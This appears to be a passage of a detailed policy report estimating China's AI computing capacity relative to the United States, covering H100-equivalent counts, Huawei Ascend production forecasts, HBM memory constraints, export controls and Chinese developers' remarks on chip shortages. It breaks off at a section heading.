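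For training, Corvino began with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. Corvino raised this by half, suspecting that Chinese laboratories understate their compute, and extrapolated to about twenty developers, plus makers of video, image and self-driving models. That gave 298 million H100e-hours a year. A chip that runs for four months a year at 80 per cent use supplies 2,336 hours, so China needs about 128,000 H100e for training. The rest is short:

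431,000 + 128,000 ≈ 558,000 H100e

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The 558,000 figure is the minimum number of chips that could do the work. Corvino divided it by 20 per cent, assuming that most of China's chips are idle at any moment because they are in transit, awaiting installation or between training runs.

Zakaria and Corvino did not compare results until both had finished, and the match surprised them, but it is weak confirmation. The last step multiplies the earlier result by five, based on the 20 per cent figure, which comes from conversations and common estimates because nobody has measured it. Corvino considers anything from 10 to 30 per cent plausible. That would put the total anywhere from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million, a range wide enough to include almost any reasonable supply count.

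Dividing the 558,000 by 20 per cent also counts idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20 per cent as the share of all chips that are doing anything at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle at night or between training runs. On average, 237,000 H100e are at work on inference and about 34,000 on training. If that is a fifth of the fleet, the fleet is only about 1.4 million, half the supply estimate and below its range. The larger figure could be right if the 20 per cent were instead the share of chips that companies have put into service, but China would then have four unused chips for every one in service, which would be odd for a country that is short of them.

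The supply count is therefore the better of the two, and it should stand or fall on its own evidence.

### China's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI estimates that the whole world had 20 million H100e at about the same date. ChinaTalk's 2.8 million is 14 per cent of that. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the world total covers only the five largest designers, and Huawei is the only Chinese company among them. Adding the smaller Chinese companies in ChinaTalk's count, which account for about 200,000 H100e, would leave the share at about 14 per cent.

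China can use one seventh of the world's compute, but it owns a smaller share. Excluding rented chips, it has 1.8 million H100e, or 9 per cent of the world total. Excluding smuggled chips as well, it has 1.4 million, or 7 per cent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is closest to this last measure because it leaves out smuggled chips and counts rented ones as the cloud company's, so a chip that Oracle owns and ByteDance rents counts as American.

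The broad measure is the right one for judging what Chinese developers can do now, because training a model on rented chips doesn't make it worse. The difference between the measures is roughly the amount of compute that stricter enforcement could affect. Grunewald estimated in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (November 2026) that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's compute. Washington can end the rentals, but smuggled chips already in China will stay there until they wear out.

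Epoch released a newer count in October 2026. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so customs records show where many of them go next. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which uses this method, 72 per cent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one. China's share of chips by number is larger, about 18 per cent, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, on a Taiwanese news site. The average chip in China is therefore a little over half as powerful as the world average.

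Customs records are stronger evidence than conversations with smugglers, though smugglers also file false declarations. The method counts chips by location, so a chip in Johor counts towards Malaysia's total whoever uses it. About 18 per cent of the world's compute is in neither the United States nor China, and companies from both countries rent some of it.

Other recent ratios are similar after allowing for differences in what they compare. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts American compute at nine times China's. Anthropic's figure of 11 assumes tighter restrictions. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) projects a ratio of six or seven for 2027 without stricter enforcement. That ratio counts only compute installed in the United States, which leaves out American companies' data centres abroad, but it counts all the compute available to Chinese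 firms, including the foreign chips they rent. It therefore somewhat understates the American advantage in usable compute.

China's government also publishes totals, in exaflops. One exaflop is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second, and an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ at 16-bit precision. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports an official total of 788 exaflops for June 2025, or about 800,000 H100s. A later government speech, which a reader pointed out to ChinaTalk, put the total at 1,590 exaflops by the end of 2025. If officials used the same precision, this is 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

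The match may be a coincidence. The two official totals imply that China doubled its capacity in six months, whereas the market research firm IDC had expected 1,037 exaflops by the end of the year. The later total probably includes machines that the earlier one did not.

Estimates from 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. Tao cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States had about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and China 15 per cent, roughly a fivefold gap. Tao also cites a RAND estimate that the American advantage in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold. The 15 per cent figure came from data on individual large clusters, like the data that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes. In a note that uses Epoch's cluster data, the Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because they include only verified systems. The change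 of method could explain the fall from 15 per cent then to 10 per cent now just as well as a real decline in China's share could.

### This year's chips and all the chips so far

Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI compute grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, roughly 70 per cent of it is less than a year old at any time. A country's share of this year's chips therefore soon becomes roughly its share of the total.

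Suppose China has 2.8 million of the world's 20 million H100e. Over the next year manufacturers add 30 million, and China gets 5 per cent of them, or 1.5 million. China's compute grows by more than half, but its share of the world total falls from 14 per cent to less than 9.

Something like this seems to be happening, though more slowly. 何 reports that the United States took 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, compared with 72 per cent for the whole period since 2022. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of Google-designed TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 70 per cent of the compute that ChinaTalk found China had at the end of 2025.

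The compute in each quarter's chip sales is growing more slowly than it did during the 2023 surge. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Even so, the world total is probably well above 50 million H100e by now, and ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million is a year out of date.

The largest ratio in the debate also compares yearly additions. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips produced in 2026, assuming that China gets no chips through exports or smuggling. The lower figure uses the speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at 8-bit precision, and the higher one uses their faster speed at 4-bit precision.

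If nothing else changed, the ratio for all chips would move towards these figures over several years. Whether it does depends on how many chips Huawei can make and how much gets past the controls.

### Countries and laboratories

Developers train models, and a national total can obscure how much compute any one of them has. Google alone owned about 5 million H100e at the start of 2026, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That is nearly twice ChinaTalk's total for all of China, which includes rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

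China's smaller total is also split among many companies. If ten companies shared 2.8 million H100e equally, each would have 280,000, less than half of what xAI had at the end of 2025. ByteDance and Alibaba surely have more than an equal share, which leaves less for everyone else. China's data centres may be smaller too. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend-based site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

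Chip ownership is also a poor guide to how many chips American laboratories use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, while Google also uses its chips for search and advertising and to serve cloud customers, including Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates what developers use, but the five it covers are all American. No comparable public estimate exists for Chinese developers. This is perhaps the most important gap in the evidence, because the lag between the best American and the best Chinese model depends on the chips available to the leading developers.

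A national total is a better guide to what a whole industry can do. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect an entire ecosystem more than individual training runs, and the chip counts support this. China's 2.8 million H100e could in principle supply a dozen clusters the size of the one xAI used for Grok 4, although many of the chips are weak, scattered or already in use. Denying China chips is therefore unlikely to stop a determined Chinese company, or a government willing to pool its companies' chips, from training one very large model. It is more likely to limit how many developers can do so, how many experiments they run beforehand and how many people can use the results.

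### What the H100 equivalent hides

A weakness of all these counts is that H100e, which Epoch AI normally calculates at 8-bit precision, doesn't reflect how fast data reaches the processor.

Comparing chips by arithmetic speed alone can understate how useful they are. Nvidia's H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed, so seven H20s count as roughly one H100, but it has very fast memory. When a model writes an answer (inference), the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token, and it often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference.

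If each of China's 1.5 million H20s counted as one H100, legal imports would rise from 460,000 to 1.7 million and China's total from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million. The world total would rise too, since other chips with fast memory would also count for more. Still, the H20s probably gave China a considerably larger share of the world's inference capacity in 2025 than of the world's H100e.

Ranking chips by arithmetic performance can even put them in the wrong order. Huawei's 910B has a total processing performance of 5,120, compared with only 2,368 for the H20, according to figures from the research firm Bernstein in *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. But a buyer who wanted to serve chatbot users would probably still have preferred the H20.

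Chip counts tend to overstate China's capacity for training. A large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow connections leave chips idle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Nvidia's links are more than ten times as fast as the standard connection on the Ascend 910C. Huawei has since built a faster network of its own, but it reaches less than half the speed of Nvidia's, and common AI software supports it less well. Nvidia will not service smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well other engineers can keep large clusters of them running.

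H100e's error for inference may also have changed direction. It probably understated China's capacity in 2025, and it may now understate the American lead. Epoch's finding that capacity for AI agents grew rapidly is based on chip sales (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*), and most new chips now go to the United States. China bought most of its H20s before the year Li studied.

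## Forecasts of how many chips China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and the main forecasts put its share at a few per cent or less through 2028. China is therefore unlikely to make up the difference soon with its own chips. But several forecasters have underestimated how many chips Huawei could make, and the outlook for 2030 is much less certain.

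### Huawei's output in 2026

Huawei accounts for about four fifths of the compute from Chinese-designed AI chips, so a forecast for Huawei is roughly a forecast for China. Epoch AI published the most detailed Huawei forecast in September 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Epoch based the Huawei figure on memory supplies, because every AI chip needs memory and the Ascend models use different kinds.

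| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Both versions of the Ascend 950 have about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, and the older 910C has about three quarters. The total is therefore

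(1.07 million × 0.51) + (0.43 million × 0.77) ≈ 0.88 million H100e

Most of Nvidia's chips this year are far more powerful than the H100, with almost four times its performance, which brings Nvidia's output to 23 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the performance, so Nvidia's output is about 26 times as large. Even at the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei, its output is 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

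More recent reports suggest that the figures for the 950DT are too high. CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) relays a broker's forecast that Huawei will supply the chip in volume only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Leaving out all 320,000 of these chips would reduce Huawei's output to about 720,000 H100e, or 3 per cent of Nvidia's.

### Why memory is the limit

HBM consists of thin memory dies, or pieces of silicon, stacked and connected vertically. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply it to Nvidia, but the United States bars its sale to China, and Chinese manufacturers have only begun to make it.

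Huawei has relied on a stockpile of foreign HBM. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that China obtained 13 million foreign stacks. Samsung shipped 7 million of them between 2 December 2024, when Washington announced the HBM controls, and 31 December, the deadline for full compliance. A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million are enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year.

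Huawei also designed a chip, the 950PR, that does not need HBM. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer one token at a time, which takes a lot of memory bandwidth. The 950PR is built for processing the prompt and has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Half of Huawei's chips this year are of this kind, so its total in H100e overstates how versatile its output is.

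Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei will depend mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. A wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts dies. Epoch assumes Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75 per cent at first to 65 per cent by 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

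With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million. The result is sensitive to timing. Two assumptions, about how quickly CXMT expands and how long a wafer takes to become a finished chip, cut Epoch's 2026 figure for this scenario by a factor of four. Without them, Huawei's share would still be only about 2 per cent.

News since September is mixed. CXMT has reportedly started trial production of HBM3E, a recent generation, and could mass-produce it in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Huawei plans to present its own HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the stacks Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). But *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei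 ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was making HBM in volume, and that nobody had identified who made the memory Huawei was shipping.

*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reported that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM for its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, because Chinese manufacturers cannot make enough. A broker in Shenzhen said that one unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Controls may not be the only reason for the rise, since HBM is scarce everywhere and Nvidia is also considering less memory for a future chip.

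Smuggling HBM on a very large scale would raise Huawei's output but leave it well below Nvidia's. Epoch calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese manufacturers supplied to it in 2028, its output would rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch estimates that the smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion, at $15 a gigabyte. If the broker's $4,000 buys a 36-gigabyte stack, the price is now about $110 a gigabyte and the total would be closer to $300 billion.

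### When chip performance becomes the problem

Epoch separates the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM into two factors:

gap in output = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

The shortage of memory explains most of the gap this year. By 2028, Chinese factories are forecast to make much more HBM, but Nvidia's chips are forecast to do far more arithmetic per gigabyte of it than Huawei's. Epoch describes this as a shift from memory to chip performance, though memory still explains slightly more of the gap in 2028.

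Huawei's chips fall behind because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, out of China. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, instead uses older machines to print fine patterns in several passes. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. After taking apart a Huawei phone chip, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) found that SMIC had matched the density of TSMC's older N6 process, but with more complexity, lower efficiency and less control over the process.

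SMIC's next process will add only about 20 per cent to that density, but Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations. Most of the gain must therefore come from larger dies or more dies per chip. Larger dies are harder to make because each is more likely to contain a defect. If 70 per cent of phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres work, only 12 per cent of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would work at the same defect density.

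Epoch expects Nvidia's best chip next year to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's, up from about seven times now. It doesn't expect Huawei to come close to Nvidia's B200, a chip from late 2024, until the end of 2028, which would leave Huawei about four years behind.

Huawei now plans to release the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 instead of late 2027, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). The chip is about as fast as an H100 and has 288 gigabytes of memory. The same memory could equip three 950DTs of the 96-gigabyte version that Epoch assumes Huawei is making, which together would have one and a half times the 960DT's arithmetic speed. As long as memory limits production, making the 960DT may therefore reduce the total computing power that Huawei can produce, although developers would need fewer chips for a given job.

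Huawei's position is better when measured by memory bandwidth, which often matters more for inference. Epoch expects Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, to produce 1.4 per cent as much bandwidth as Nvidia in 2026 and 3.2 per cent in 2028. China would still be far behind, but the gap in 2028 would be a third as large as the H100e figures imply.

### What stacking might change from 2030

Huawei's long-term way around SMIC's limits is a technique called LogicFolding, which bonds one layer of processor circuits on top of another. A chip can then hold more transistors without SMIC having to print smaller ones, and signals can take short vertical paths instead of long routes across the chip. Huawei is using the technique first in phone chips, and reports that the 2026 version has 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre than the 2025 version. It plans the first Ascend chip made this way for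 2030, and aims in 2031 to match the transistor density of a process several generations beyond SMIC's.

Phone chips are much easier to stack than AI chips. A stack works only if both of its dies work. At the defect rate in the earlier example, about half of the stacks made from small phone dies would work, compared with roughly one in eight for 400-square-millimetre dies, like those in the Ascend 950, and about 1 per cent for 800-square-millimetre dies. These figures ignore failures in bonding the layers. Heat is also hard to remove from a stack, and AI chips draw hundreds of watts, whereas a phone chip draws about 10.

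China has some advantages in stacking chips. Its companies have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and export controls do not cover most of the machines that bond dies together. Besi, a Dutch company and a leading maker of these machines, made 45 per cent of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from 27 per cent in the first half of the year. But Nvidia expects to start shipping stacked chips in 2028, made with TSMC's much finer process. Stacking is therefore more likely to keep Huawei from falling further behind than to help it catch up with Nvidia.

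China's growing memory industry could matter more by 2030. In an optimistic scenario for that year, Epoch assumes that Chinese factories process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30 per cent of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. If Nvidia's output keeps growing, Huawei's 2030 output would be a smaller percentage of Nvidia's in the same year.

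In absolute terms, though, 12 million H100e is half of Nvidia's output this year and more than four times ChinaTalk's count of all the compute China could use at the end of 2025. By 2030, a policy meant to keep China below some fixed amount of compute might have failed even if one meant to preserve a ratio could still succeed. Epoch calls the 12 million figure far rougher than its other estimates, partly because Huawei has not published the specifications of the chip Epoch assumes.

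### How other forecasts compare

McGuire reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 by a simpler method, multiplying the number of chips each company might make by the performance per chip in its published plans. In McGuire's central case, Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. Their total performance would be less than 3 per cent of that of Nvidia's chips, falling to 1 per cent by 2027. McGuire also doubled all three chip counts for a case intended to be "very aggressive".

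The Institute for Progress instead compared the two countries' output. It estimated China's production from its capacity to make processor dies and HBM.

| Forecast | Comparison | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high case | Huawei to Nvidia | 5% | 4% | 2% | – |
| Institute for Progress | China to US | 1–4% | 1–2% | – | – |
| Epoch AI, all memory | Huawei to Nvidia | – | under 4% | – | – |
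| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | Huawei to Nvidia | – | about 0.5% | – | about 1% |

For 2026, comparing countries gives much the same result as comparing companies. Adding other Chinese designers would raise Epoch's total for China to about 1.1 million H100e. Adding Google's chips at their recent rate of about 2 million H100e a quarter would raise the American total to about 31 million. China's share would then be about 3.5 per cent, roughly twice the top of the Institute for Progress range. Foreign memory and the 950PR probably explain most of the difference.

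Patel and colleagues are more optimistic about China's capacity to make processors. They estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and said that Huawei was building its own factories. If SMIC used all that capacity for Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. They calculated that, with enough HBM, Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That would be about 3.9 million H100e, or 17 per cent of Epoch's estimate for Nvidia.

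The wafer figures are uncertain. In February 2026 Nikkei reported that China was producing fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers, presumably a month, and wanted to reach 100,000 within one or two years, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). Nikkei's production figure is less than half of SemiAnalysis's, perhaps because Nikkei's is for output and SemiAnalysis's is for capacity. Beijing also hopes to add 500,000 wafers by 2030, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). The planned increases are only targets, and extra processors would be of little use without memory. But they mean China's output could rise quickly if it had enough HBM, so the low forecasts depend heavily on HBM remaining scarce.

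### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most forecasts of Huawei's production in 2025 were far too low, if Epoch's later estimate is right.

| Published | Source | Chips in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | US Commerce Department | 200,000 (all of China) |
| July 2025 | Huawei's target, as Epoch AI reported it | 400,000 |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 |
| December 2025 | McGuire, central case | 400,000 |
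| December 2025 | McGuire, high case | 800,000 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI, looking back | 800,000 |

McGuire described 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had published almost exactly that number three months earlier. McGuire credits SemiAnalysis with a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 for 2025, which is close to what Patel and colleagues expected China's own HBM to support in 2026. Epoch relies on SemiAnalysis for much of its data, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources would be.

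The low forecasts underestimated the number of chips but were less wrong about what Chinese industry could make itself. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC in breach of the export controls, in addition to the foreign HBM. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC processors and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Much of the 2025 output was therefore assembled from foreign parts, and Huawei cannot repeat it once they run out. That output also reflects a failure to enforce the controls, and anyone who forecasts Chinese production from Chinese factories alone will miss the effect of the next such failure.

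Patel and colleagues were right about 2025 but probably underestimated Chinese production in 2026. They thought CXMT could supply enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends in 2026, so they expected China to make fewer than in 2025 unless it smuggled in more HBM. Their estimate is very close to Epoch's figure of 240,000 for chips with Chinese HBM. But the HBM stockpile lasted longer than they expected, and Huawei designed the 950PR around slower memory, which they dismissed as unsuitable for leading models.

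Bloomberg's sources also gave a low forecast in September 2025. They expected 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies in all for 2026, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. Each 910C contains two dies, so the 910Cs would use 1.2 million dies and leave enough for at most 400,000 other chips. The total would be at most 1 million chips, compared with Epoch's 1.5 million.

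Even after correcting for these errors, Huawei produces far less than Nvidia. Doubling McGuire's 2025 figure put Huawei's output at 5 per cent of Nvidia's, and forecasts would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more for the two companies to be close competitors.

### Whether many weak chips can replace a few strong ones

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued on a podcast in spring 2026 that weak chips were no great obstacle for China. He called AI "a parallel computing problem" and suggested that China could use four or ten times as many chips because its energy was free. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes the exchange and disputes his argument. Huawei takes a view similar to Huang's. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in 2025 that the company relied on clusters of weaker chips to reach similar computing power, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei bets on chip clusters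 to rival Nvidia* (2025).

Huang's argument works for a single data centre. Huawei's CloudMatrix system connects 384 of its 910Cs, whereas Nvidia connects 72 chips in one rack. Based on Epoch AI's listed chip speeds, the Huawei system does about 1.8 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as a rack of B200s, but it needs more than five times as many chips and more than three times as much electricity. This can be a reasonable trade where power is cheap and a developer badly wants the compute. About 400,000 Ascend 950s, a little over a quarter of this year's output, would match the arithmetic speed of the 200,000 processors that xAI used for Grok 4.

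China as a whole cannot make up for weaker chips by using more of them, because Huawei cannot make enough. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia. To match the computing power of Nvidia's 2026 output, it would need about 45 million Ascend 950s, 30 times its actual production. Cheap electricity doesn't help, because China isn't short of power.

Huang also said that China makes 60 per cent of the world's "mainstream" chips. ChinaTalk replies that these include the simple chips in cars and washing machines. It calculates that a B200 is about 20,000 times as fast as a typical car microcontroller.

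ChinaTalk adds that weak chips work together less well than their combined arithmetic speed suggests. One reason is that new Nvidia chips can calculate faster, with little loss of quality, by representing numbers with 4 bits instead of 8. Older chips cannot do this, but the Ascend 950 can, so this disadvantage is shrinking.

Communication between chips is a more lasting problem. Eight B200s can read 64 terabytes a second from their own memory but exchange only 14.4 terabytes a second with one another. The more chips a developer needs for a job, the more of the data has to cross the slower connections. Chips normally wait for late results before they continue, so slow communication mostly makes training slower and more expensive, although at some point the delay and expense make a training run impractical. ChinaTalk's warning that training may fail altogether therefore seems too strong.

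Huawei is now trying to connect 8,192 chips in a system called a SuperPoD. At that scale it cannot give every chip a full-speed connection to every other, so distant chips share links that may become congested. Mixture-of-experts models suit such a system quite well. They consist of many specialised parts and use only a few for each token, so a developer can spread the parts over thousands of chips and send small messages between them. Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how fast its system is for other work.

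Software adds to the difficulty. Epoch reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia when it couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. A better test will come in 2027, when DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Ascend 950s, according to DIGITIMES (2026).

Huawei's chips are much better substitutes for Nvidia's in inference. Epoch assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, Nvidia's chip gives 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two give the same memory bandwidth per dollar. A Chinese company that could get enough 950DTs might therefore pay little extra to serve its users.

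### Whether controls speed up China's own industry

Some critics argue that denying China chips gives it a reason to build an industry that will eventually not need American chips. Quite a lot of evidence supports this. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei bought practically no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but was the world's fourth-largest buyer in 2024, when it spent $7.3 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others.

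In *The Great Decoupling*, Park reports that Bernstein expects Huawei to have about half of the Chinese AI chip market in 2026 and Nvidia's share to be 8 per cent, down from 39 per cent in 2024. Alibaba buys from Huawei but also has its own chip designer, T-Head, which is now building large multi-chip systems too, according to DIGITIMES.

Chinese companies are also helping each other in ways they might not if Nvidia's chips were easy to buy. DeepSeek is working with Huawei on the design of future chips, according to The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*. Epoch thinks such cooperation could become self-reinforcing, because developers who make heavy demands on Ascend chips will expose faults that Huawei can fix.

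After Washington tightened its rules on foreign chip factories and packaging companies in November 2026, the Shanghai chip designer Biren said it had already replaced the affected components and services with Chinese ones. An analyst quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) expects the restrictions to hurt companies like Biren at first but thinks they may later speed up Chinese manufacturing.

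Supporters of controls reply that Beijing wanted self-reliance anyway. In its 2017 AI plan, it named hardware as a weak point, five years before the first ban on leading AI chips, and large state investments followed. SMIC was already shipping 7-nanometre chips by the time of that ban, according to Ahmad and Wagner. That timing is weaker evidence than the plan, because Washington had begun to restrict chipmaking equipment during the first Trump administration. According to American Affairs, a policy journal, competition over AI increasingly drives China's effort to make its own chipmaking tools. Controls may therefore have sped up an existing push for self-reliance.

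The Institute for Progress argues that selling chips to China would do little to slow its chipmaking programme, because Beijing can require companies to buy Chinese chips whatever Washington does. Beijing's restrictions on imported Nvidia chips support this. American chips would then add to China's supply instead of replacing Chinese ones.

Huawei's growing market share also does not by itself show that it is making more chips, because its share rises whenever Nvidia sells less. Huawei can already sell everything it makes, and capacity, not demand, limits the 950DT, according to the note that CFi.CN relays. More orders cannot increase HBM output this year, though the money from them can pay for factories that will produce it later.

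Controls on finished chips probably increase the number of chips China can make, because they give Huawei customers and money. Controls on production probably reduce it by withholding the machines and memory Huawei needs to serve those customers. Chip denial is therefore more likely to backfire if Washington lets the equipment through. Patel and colleagues criticised the United States for leaving CXMT off its main trade blacklist, and Japan and the Netherlands for matching American equipment controls months late or not at all.

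A rough comparison shows how much chip denial would have to increase Chinese production to make up for the sales it prevents. McGuire considered a case in which Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026. Those chips would have more than three times the computing power of everything Huawei will make this year, so chip denial cannot yet have created enough extra production to make up for them. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, extra production of 3 million H100e would be between a sixth and a quarter of Huawei's output. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the growth in Huawei's output would have happened without the controls.

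## What Chinese developers say about chip shortages

Leaders of China's main AI developers have complained of chip shortages since at least 2024, and their companies' spending mostly supports the claim. They can describe how a developer uses its chips and what it would do with more, which chip counts and production forecasts don't show. But almost all of them also described shortages of data, capital, customers or willingness to take risks, and most had something to gain from what they said.

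### Liang Wenfeng's 2024 interview

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer, which at first paid for all of DeepSeek's work. In July 2024 a Chinese business publication asked him whether DeepSeek planned to raise outside money. He replied that money had "never been the problem" and that the problem was the bans on shipping advanced chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of the interview.

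Liang also estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because weaker model designs and training methods doubled the requirement and poorer use of data doubled it again. The chip bans made this gap in methods harder to cope with but did not directly cause it. If methods improve tenfold a year, a fourfold deficit is equivalent to a lag of about seven months.

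Elsewhere in the interview, Liang said that Chinese innovation lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people, not capital. He said the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation, rather than the one or two years people often cited. Quoted alone, the line about chip bans therefore makes his diagnosis seem much simpler than it was.

### The leaked investor meeting

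DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in outside money in 2026. Liang spoke to investors in May, and minutes and a transcript of the meeting leaked in July. According to Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Liang told them, "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources." He attributed every difference in talent, models and applications to differences in compute.

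DeepSeek has not confirmed that the documents are authentic, as Feng (2026) noted in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* when they went viral in China. DeepSeek suspended a second funding round partly because online reports of Liang's comments had frustrated him, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Fan and Li (2026) in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. This gives the documents some indirect support, so the meeting probably took place and some of the remarks are probably real.

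The support for any particular number is much weaker, since all the numbers come from one recording. kuber.studio's *DeepSeeks Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog*, a blog post based on a Chinese transcript, warns that software transcribed and translated the text. It also says the host had begged the audience not to spread the figures.

Accounts differ on how far Chinese AI developers lag behind American ones. Zhang reports that DeepSeek trails the leading American companies by 12 to 18 months. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, gives six to 18 months for China's industry. In the translation that the blogger Wu (2026) provides in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, Liang mentions six to 12 months, 12 to 18 months and two years in a single remark. Wu concludes that nobody can infer a precise lag from it, which seems right.

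### The one-twentieth figure

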